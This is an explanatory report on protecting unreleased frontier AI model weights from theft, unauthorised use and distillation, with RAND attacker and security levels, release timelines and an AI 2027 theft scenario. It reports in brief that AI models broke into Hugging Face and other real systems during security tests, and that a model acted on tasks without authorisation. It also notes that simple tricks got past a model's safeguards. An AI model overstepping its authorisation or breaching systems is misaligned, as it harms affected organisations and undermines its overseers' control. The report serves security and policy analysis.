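# Protecting unreleased frontier AI models between training and release

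## What is the pre-deployment window, and what could be stolen in it?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence when it is developed. Companies that build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rarely release a new one as soon as it works. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) describes how developers usually use a model internally first, testing and adjusting it for weeks or months before a possible public release. The pre-deployment window runs from the first saved copy with new capabilities to the day the model is generally available to outside customers. During that time, the developer may be the only one with a model that has those capabilities, but contractors, evaluators and selected customers often get access before the public does.

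### Weights, checkpoints and APIs

A large language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Everything the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, said that weights mostly sit in data centres, although researchers at some companies still kept copies on their laptops.

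RAND concentrated on weights because running a stolen model costs far less than training one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A rival who wants to reproduce such weights needs comparable computing power, data and expertise. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and the computing power to run the model. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND estimated the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), so GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

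Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Anthropic calls its own "snapshots". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's training and tests, mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful only" version. A helpful-only model follows instructions without refusing harmful ones. Researchers use it to find out what the model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards, meaning the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use. There are therefore several versions of a model to steal, and a thief might prefer another version to the final, best-behaved one.

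Ordinary customers never receive these files. They send requests through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the developer's machines or a cloud company's, and get back only the answers. Since every request passes through those machines, the provider can log, filter or refuse it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, contrasted this with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It noted that people who run a model on their own computers keep their data private, and that the developer is less able to monitor what they do. Someone running a stolen model would likewise keep their data private and be harder for the developer to monitor.

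### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because Anthropic documented most of the stages it went through. The first was pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic used web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The people with access at this stage are mainly the staff who run the training and whoever operates the data centre.

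Post-training then turned the model into an assistant with the behaviour Anthropic wanted. This stage commonly involves outsiders. Anthropic hires crowd workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. These workers need to talk to a model, but they don't need its weights. They can have a very large number of conversations, and the usual safeguards may be missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such lapse, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and concerned the company's models in general.

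The next stage was internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model for real work such as coding and research. Early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026.

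Writers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, quotes an influential definition under which only the developing organisation has access to the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged tasks inside a company, such as AI research or maintaining training infrastructure, even if outsiders can also use it. The broader definition is more useful for security because releasing a model does not end its access to sensitive systems.

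Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to external testers, including government organisations. They examined its abilities in cyberattack, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as the risk of humans losing control of it.

On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced a restricted release of Mythos Preview. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Without human help, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided against general release largely for that reason.

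Anthropic released that model's successor on 9 June 2026 as a single set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to its *System Card* (2026). It released Fable 5 to the general public with additional safeguards, and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, with some of those safeguards lifted. Its launch announcement quoted companies that had tried Fable 5 before the release, including the payments company Stripe, which had used it to convert a codebase of 50 million lines.

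So the stages overlap. Staff can be using a model while evaluators test it and early customers try it, and training may continue throughout. General release does not always give the public access to everything the weights can do. From 9 June the public could use Fable 5, but not the cyberattack skills that Mythos 5's users had from the same weights. Someone who stole the weights in July would have had those skills too, because Fable 5's new safeguards were separate programs that screened requests and were not part of the weights.

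Some models never reach customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model, apparently stronger than Mythos, that it did not intend to release. The Anthropic risk report that described this model also mentioned a "Model 1", which the company did not expect to deploy widely even among its own staff, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). This may become more common. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal and a fifth expected public release. That is a small sample of opinion, but one participant gave a concrete reason for keeping such models internal: a released model risks distillation,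 in which somebody trains another model on its outputs to acquire some of its abilities. A company could avoid this by keeping its strongest model private and selling cheaper models distilled from it, but the private model would then stay in the pre-deployment window indefinitely.

### Three kinds of loss

News reports tend to use "leak" for three different events, and what a developer can do next depends a good deal on which one happened.

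Weight theft means copying a model's weights without permission. Delaney and colleagues say this takes the model entirely out of the developer's control. The new holder can train away its refusals, use it to speed up AI research, or misuse it on a large scale with nobody watching. No one can recall the file, since its holder can make more copies and run them on machines the developer will never see. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had been "irreversibly leaked".

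Unauthorised use means sending requests to a model one has no right to use, for instance with a stolen password or a partner's login. The weights stay where they were, so the developer can revoke the login or switch off the whole model, which it could not do with a stolen copy. Anthropic switched off access to two models in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access for all users (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026), because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

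However, an intruder whose access is revoked still has any working cyberattack they used the model to write. If they collected enough of the model's answers, they may also be able to train another model to imitate it. This is called distillation, and RAND lists it among the ways of stealing a model for this reason. Heavy unauthorised use can therefore end in something close to weight theft, although the imitation has only some of the original's abilities.

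The third loss is disclosure of information about a model. The least serious cases are leaks of its name, test scores or release date. These don't give anyone the model's abilities, but a competitor can still profit from this kind of information. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that details of how a company divides its computing power could reveal a new training run well before release.

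Technical know-how is one of the more serious things that could be stolen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives a measure of its value: between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a roughly threefold cut each year. Such a method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so it can leak without anyone moving a large file. Once a rival has understood it, the developer cannot take it back. Weight theft can also expose know-how, because the weights reveal some of the techniques behind them.

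### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the discussion of these risks uses terms from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted possible attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a rough size, duration and budget for a single operation.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget up to |
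|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

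Insiders fit the third row awkwardly. A disgruntled researcher has nowhere near a million dollars or ten accomplices, but already has access that an outside group would have to gain. RAND grouped insiders with these outside groups because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. An attacker might exploit unpatched software, bribe an employee, or find a second copy of the weights somewhere less secure. The experts judged eight of the 38 likely to be feasible only for OC4 or OC5. RAND also warned that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so excellent network security helps little if there is a spare copy on a less secure system.

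The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker:

- SL1 should stop amateurs, mostly with standard measures such as multifactor login and access logs.
- SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, and requires among other things that weights stay on servers and off personal devices.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, partly by letting authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.
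- SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state agencies, with measures such as hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and keeps weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use.

RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore harder to assess than a claim to have reached SL2.

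RAND intended these protections for five settings: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, public API service, and installation on another organisation's premises. The first three normally begin before the public has any access and continue after release.

Later work has kept using this vocabulary. Thiergart's 2025 talk relied on the five levels, and in July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales and built a parallel set of levels for know-how, with 44 attack vectors. The 2024 report is a poor guide to how well any company protects its models today, so judging that requires newer evidence.

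## How long do frontier models stay unreleased?

A frontier model usually stays unreleased for one to several months, and some are never released. A more exact range is hard to give because developers announce the day a model goes on sale but often say little about when their own staff began using it. Counting from the end of training is also difficult, since a developer may keep training a model that its staff already use. One older case and four from 2026 have enough dates for a rough comparison.

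### Dates for five models

GPT-4, the older case, finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card (2023). OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that month and released it to paying ChatGPT users on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. Some people had already used it without knowing, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 since its preview in February.

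Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest starting date among the recent models. Staff began using it on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the Project Glasswing partners got it on 7 April. By then, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff were using it heavily for coding, generating data and other work. External testers must have had it before the partners did, since Anthropic took their results into account in the risk assessment it published on 7 April.

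Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June, 15 weeks after its staff started using that model, it released Fable 5, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, described as the first widespread release from this more powerful tier of models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, also spent time unreleased, and Anthropic mentioned "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before the launch.

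Anthropic disclosed its unreleased "Model 2" in a risk report on 14 August. The report covered events up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz pointed out, so the model was probably in use by then. Staff use it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

How far Model 2 is ahead of the public models depends on the measure. On Anthropic's index of general capability, it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, a gap that Mowshowitz equated with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's ability, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal tool a full range of skills. However, the older Mythos Preview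 scored 54.8% on the researcher test, higher than Mythos 5, so that test is not a reliable guide to general ability either.

The earliest firm date for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 7 August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that after several days of internal tests it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Critical is the highest grade in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on precautions for dangerous models. A model reaches this grade if it can find zero-day flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal.

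OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it confirmed the critical rating and judged the safeguards strong enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow "over the coming days" (announcement quoted in Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). By 11 September, some of the model's capabilities were generally available, while others were restricted or only announced (Digital Matters, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

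Almost four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning and the launch. OpenAI did not give the original launch date in either post, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

| Model | End of training or first internal use | First outside access | General release | Source for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended August 2022 | Testers recruited from August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 system card and launch |
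| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use from 24 February 2026 | Testers before 7 April 2026, partners on 7 April | None | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Staff use before 9 June 2026 | Testers before 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 only | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Probably in use by 15 July 2026 | No external release planned as of August 2026 | None planned as of August 2026 | Mowshowitz; Axios |
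| GPT-6 Astra | In internal tests by 7 August 2026 | Selected organisations on 3 September 2026 | Between 3 and 11 September 2026 | OpenAI; Willison; Digital Matters |

"Before" and "by" mark the latest possible start, based on the date of a document or launch. The real windows were longer than these dates imply, perhaps much longer.

The table's figures for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview measure different intervals, so they don't show a fall from seven months to six weeks. GPT-4's seven months run from the end of training to general release, while Mythos Preview's six weeks run from first staff use to a restricted release. Mythos Preview and Astra are also unusual. Anthropic and OpenAI published so much about them because the models' cyber abilities were alarming, and a routine upgrade may well reach release faster.

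### How the window ends

A frontier model's unreleased period usually ends in general release, though sometimes without all of the model's abilities, as with Fable 5. When Astra went on sale, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work. Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders, was to follow.

A restricted release can also last for months. Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got anything comparable, and some contractors had unauthorized access for about two weeks in April. Anthropic held back general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, could name only one earlier model that its developer had at first withheld from the public entirely, OpenAI's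 GPT-2. OpenAI withheld it as a precaution against effects it could not predict, whereas Anthropic was reacting to abilities it had already seen in tests.

The restriction has continued beyond the model it began with. Anthropic still sells its most capable models in pairs, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Anthropic developed the Fable models to offer Mythos-level capabilities more broadly, so the public still lacks access to some of the cyber and biology skills in these weights.

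Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview and went first to the Glasswing partners, who then had little reason to use the older model. Replacing a model makes it less interesting but doesn't delete its weights.

Other models are never released, including Model 2 and an OpenAI model that the company has not publicly named. The unnamed model played a key role in a cybersecurity test during which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since deactivated it.

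Outsiders can find it hard to tell a cancelled model from a delayed one. At the end of September, Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests found problems with safety and with how it handled tasks without authorisation. On the same day, Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) described a likely delay.

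### How the window reopened in June 2026

Evidence supports the reports that a US government order removed Fable 5 from public access in June 2026. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it, so early accounts relied on Anthropic's description. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, also lists the order and its withdrawal.

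For the 19 days until access returned, Fable 5 was in much the same position as before its launch, because Anthropic had the weights and outside customers could not use the model. Access was in one respect tighter than in an ordinary pre-deployment window. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, who could normally use an unreleased model (Fortune, 2026). However, customers kept whatever they had produced with Fable 5 in the first three days after its launch.

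A company that relaxes its security on launch day may therefore have to tighten it again at very short notice.

### Why a developer nearly always has an unreleased model

Developers start work on the next model before releasing the current one. On 28 August, six days before Astra's launch, OpenAI resumed a large training run as part of its work on future versions of Astra. A month later, the press was reporting on internal tests of GPT-6.1. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, mentioned "more capable models arriving in the coming months", and Model 2 was probably in use about five weeks later.

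Anthropic releases models often enough that it is unlikely to have periods without an unreleased one. It released Mythos Preview on 7 April, Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the next version, Fable 5.1, by 3 September, when Willison compared its price with Astra's. These releases are nine to twelve weeks apart. If each model spends six weeks in internal use first, as Mythos Preview did, staff are using an unreleased model at least half the time. An unreleased model must exist for more of the time than that, because the first capable checkpoint exists before staff get a version they can work with.

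Developers also train models they never meant to sell. Anthropic told Axios that its normal research involves training and testing many exploratory versions, and that Model 2 was one of them. Most such versions probably add little to what the public can already use. Anthropic's Model 1, for example, is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so a thief would gain less by stealing it. But occasionally an exploratory version turns out to be the company's best model, as Model 2 apparently did.

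### What makes the window longer or shorter

Testing adds some time, though not always much. Anthropic's review before letting staff use Mythos Preview took 24 hours. Fixing what the tests reveal can take far longer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many jobs involving Astra were also waiting for engineers to move them to better-isolated systems. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic paused higher-risk training on pre-release models for several weeks after Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests that summer.

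These pauses gave both companies time to make the models safer and their systems harder to break into, but they also kept valuable weights in the pre-deployment window for longer. A pause reduces the risk of theft only if the company uses the time to protect the weights. OpenAI's measures for Astra in August included stronger weight protection and encryption.

Governments can also lengthen the time a model stays unreleased. In August, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. Such a review happens before launch, when a developer can plan for it, as Anthropic could not with the June order.

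Competition, however, pushes companies to release models sooner, although the evidence is mostly indirect. In *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, Ruberry (2026) presents Astra as OpenAI's attempt to regain the initiative. OpenAI gave it the same price as Anthropic's Fable 5. A company in that position loses customers with every week of delay.

Developers can release a model sooner by launching with overly strict safeguards and loosening them later. Anthropic did this with Fable 5. To release the model safely and quickly, it tuned the filters to catch some harmless requests, and it expected the filters to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. OpenAI likewise warned that Astra's safeguards would at first interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended.

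Competition can also keep a model unreleased. Mowshowitz suggested that one possible reason for not releasing Model 2 is worry that it would speed up other developers. Anthropic has this concern about its public models too, so it gave Fable 5 filters that block help with building frontier language models.

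## Why might stolen weights be worth most before release?

Stolen weights are worth most to a thief who has no other way to get the same abilities. Once the developer sells access to a model, the thief can buy the use of some of those abilities, and a few months later may be able to download a different model that is just as good. Before release, neither option exists. How much this matters depends on the thief, since a criminal group that wants to break into computers has different needs from a state that wants to build its own frontier models.

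### No rival has the capability yet

Claude Mythos Preview shows how long such a lead can last. After finding a flaw in a program, an attacker has to turn it into something usable, such as a way to read protected memory, and then often has to combine several such steps into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as far better at this than earlier models. Someone who stole the weights in March 2026 would have had an ability that almost nobody else outside Anthropic had.

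A free substitute arrived in August. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview can. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

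Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to call Z.ai's free model dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GLM-5.3 and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. If the comparison with Mythos Preview is right, a thief who took that model's weights in late February, when staff began using it, would have been about six months ahead of anyone who waited for a free equivalent. A thief who took them in early April would have been less than five months ahead.

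*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already caught up so far that nobody could reserve powerful hacking tools for well-meaning users. That was probably premature. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the best open-weight models of the time, including Z.ai's June model, GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its report, matches them with closed models released four to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview. Uren's argument was much stronger two months later.

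Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones differ because people measure different things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from each major open-weight model's release date to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score for general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, which also has a separate index of general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

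| Source | What it measured | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days (about three months) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Four months on average since January 2026 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Six to seven months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | Four to seven months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | Four to six months on public questions, eight to ten on private ones |

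The larger gap on private questions suggests that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can train on the questions. The general gap shows no clear sign of closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025, slightly less than the figure for 2026. In cybersecurity, however, the gap has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

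Raschka's figure also depends on the day it is measured. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

Most of these estimates measure the gap from the day a closed model came out. A thief who takes a model before release also gains the weeks between the theft and the release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For Mythos Preview, the period of staff use before the restricted release would alone add six weeks to a gap measured from that release.

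### Defenders have not prepared

A software flaw is useful to an attacker until the program's makers fix it and users install the fix. If attackers and makers get a model on the same day, the makers can at least start searching their own code with it immediately. A thief who gets the model before release can collect flaws before the makers can use it to look for them.

Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, which gave them a head start on attackers with comparable models. A thief who had the weights in late February could have started the same search six weeks before the partners did. The thief could have used any flaw found in that time at least until a partner found it too.

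Finding a flaw does not protect users immediately, because the fix still has to reach their computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the period between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser before it ships them in an update. The researchers gave these fixes to GLM-5.3, which worked out what flaw each one repaired and built an attack on it. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per release. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords.

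Slow patching complicates the case for guarding models most closely before release. Defenders who use a powerful model to find thousands of software flaws must also publish thousands of fixes, each of which gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Many organisations will still be installing those fixes months after launch. A stolen model therefore loses its value for hacking gradually, as users update their software, and keeps some of it well after release. Faster catch-up by open-weight models also leaves defenders less time to prepare, as AISI warned in remarks reported by The Decoder.

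So far there is little public evidence of the damage people feared. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. That is a fair reason to doubt that hacking ability turns into disasters within weeks, but it is weaker evidence about theft before release. Careful attackers try to avoid being identified. Glasswing partners had also been fixing flaws for more than four months by the time GLM-5.3 arrived, whereas a thief in February would have faced software that nobody had yet checked with such a model.

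### The thief can speed up its own AI research

A state or a rival developer may want a stolen model mainly to help it build better models. The best-known account of such a theft is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), in which an American company called OpenBrain trains its models to do AI research. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which it keeps from the public, partly because the model is dangerous and partly so that the company can concentrate on using it for research. Chinese spies steal the model in February.

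The scenario measures the benefit with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as in a week and a half without it. Agent-1, the previous model, begins at about that level, so stealing it could speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. Agent-2 has a multiplier of 3.

These multipliers apply only to progress from better algorithms, which according to the paper is about half of AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power, which stolen weights do not supply. The gain from one theft is still large. If the two halves simply add up, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast, and a multiplier of 3 makes it twice as fast.

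In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors. He was arguing for slower development and did not quantify the effect. But if he is right, a company's best internal model is now a research tool that its competitors lack, and each month with it is worth more than a month with an earlier model would have been.

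Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that a company whose AI makes research ten times as fast needs SL5 protection against weight theft, enough to give a top-priority Chinese operation an 80–90% chance of failing over two years. Soon afterwards, the company would need similar protection for its algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised internal use of the model. Otherwise, an intruder could do weapons research on the company's own machines without copying the weights. Greenblatt's threshold depends on how much the model speeds up research, so a company could cross it long before a launch, or with a model it never launches.

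*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists information security as one of four minimum safeguards for companies whose AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. One fear behind such proposals is that a thief will be less careful than the developer. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a list of problems for people who want to work in this field, describes a state or company that steals a model capable of improving itself, runs it without proper safety measures and loses control of the result.

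Research gains also last longer than hacking gains. A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix, but a better training method still works after the model that helped find it has become ordinary. A thief who starts two months earlier may therefore keep part of that lead after the stolen model is out of date.

Release doesn't necessarily end this advantage. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is already selling Agent-1 when its executives start to worry that stealing the weights could speed up China's research by nearly 50%. The scenario evidently assumes that buying access would not give China the same benefit.

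### The victim may not know what the thief can do

A developer whose model is stolen before release may not yet know how capable the model is. OpenAI needed more than three weeks after its first warning about GPT-6 Astra to confirm the model's critical rating. If someone had stolen a copy during that time, OpenAI could not have told the government how serious the theft was. The thief might also train the copy further, and the developer's test results would then understate what the stolen version could do.

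Other potential victims would know even less. In *AI 2027*, only Agent-2's immediate team, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, a few dozen US officials and a large number of Chinese spies know everything the model can do. A bank or a software company has no reason to prepare for attacks by a model it has never heard of. After a public launch, either could at least read the test results and try the model on its own systems.

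However, the theft in the scenario is noticed. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer, the company tells the White House, and the president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese project, which do little damage. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a related scenario, China also steals Agent-2 in an operation that is "not subtle". In both stories China benefits even though the Americans know that it has the model. Secrecy would help a thief, but the case for guarding unreleased models doesn't depend on the theft going unnoticed.

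A thief who wants to stay hidden must also use the model sparingly. Each attack that uses an unfamiliar technique gives investigators evidence, and a rival developer that suddenly improves will attract questions. Private research is easier to conceal than a wave of attacks, so secrecy is probably most valuable to the states and companies that want the model for research.

### What the thief still needs

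Weights are useless without computers to run them on, and even a model's own developer can have too few. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

A thief does not have to serve the model to the public, though. Attacks like those on Firefox cost about $1,000 each with GLM-5.3, and a criminal group could still afford them with a larger stolen model that cost several times as much to run. A shortage of computing power matters far more for research. Greenblatt calls computing power for experiments one of the main drivers of better algorithms, perhaps the main one. A thief can use a stolen model to generate ideas for thousands of experiments, but needs enough computing power to run both the experiments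 and the model.

This is a handicap for China, the thief in both scenarios. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. That is close to the 12% that *AI 2027* assumed for China in mid-2026. So a Chinese developer with a copy of the best American model would progress more slowly than the company it stole from, though it could still progress faster than before the theft.

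The thief also needs capable engineers. After the theft in *AI 2027*, the Chinese developer has to work hard to get Agent-2 running efficiently. Russian spies in the same story routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these are of little use to a country without a serious AI project of its own. Many attackers who might manage to copy the weights could therefore benefit only by selling them to someone better equipped.

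An early checkpoint may also lack the abilities that make the finished model worth stealing. GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The improvement between June and August must therefore have come mostly from later training. Someone who stole only a base model would have to repeat that training, which a rival developer could probably do but a criminal group could not. For most thieves, the best time to steal is probably late in the period before release, when the model works well but nobody outside the developer can use it.

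### A worked example

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a developer has a capable model at month 0 and releases it through an API at month 2. At month 8, someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The six months between the two releases are close to Barry's figure for cybersecurity and about twice Raschka's figure for general ability.

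Before release, the stolen weights are worth 1 unit a month to the thief. After release, the thief could get part of that value by using the API like any other customer. Call that part *a*, so that having the weights adds only 1 − *a* a month. After month 8 they add nothing, because the thief could download an equally good model. The value of a theft is the sum of what the weights add in each remaining month:

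- For a theft at month *t* before release, the value is (2 − *t*) + 6 × (1 − *a*).
- For a theft at month *t* between release and month 8, the value is (8 − *t*) × (1 − *a*).

With *a* = 0.5, for example, a theft at month 0 brings 2 units before release and 3 afterwards, or 5 in total.

| Share of value available through the API (*a*) | Theft at month 0 | Theft at month 2 | Theft at month 5 | Month 0 compared with month 2 |
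|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1.3 times as much |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 times as much |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 times as much |

Early theft is worth more in every row, but the reason depends on *a*. When *a* is 0, the API is no use to the thief and a month with the weights is worth the same before and after release, so the early thief gains only by having the weights for more months. When *a* is 0.9, the weights lose nine-tenths of their monthly value on release day, and the early thief gets more than three-quarters of the total value in the first two months.

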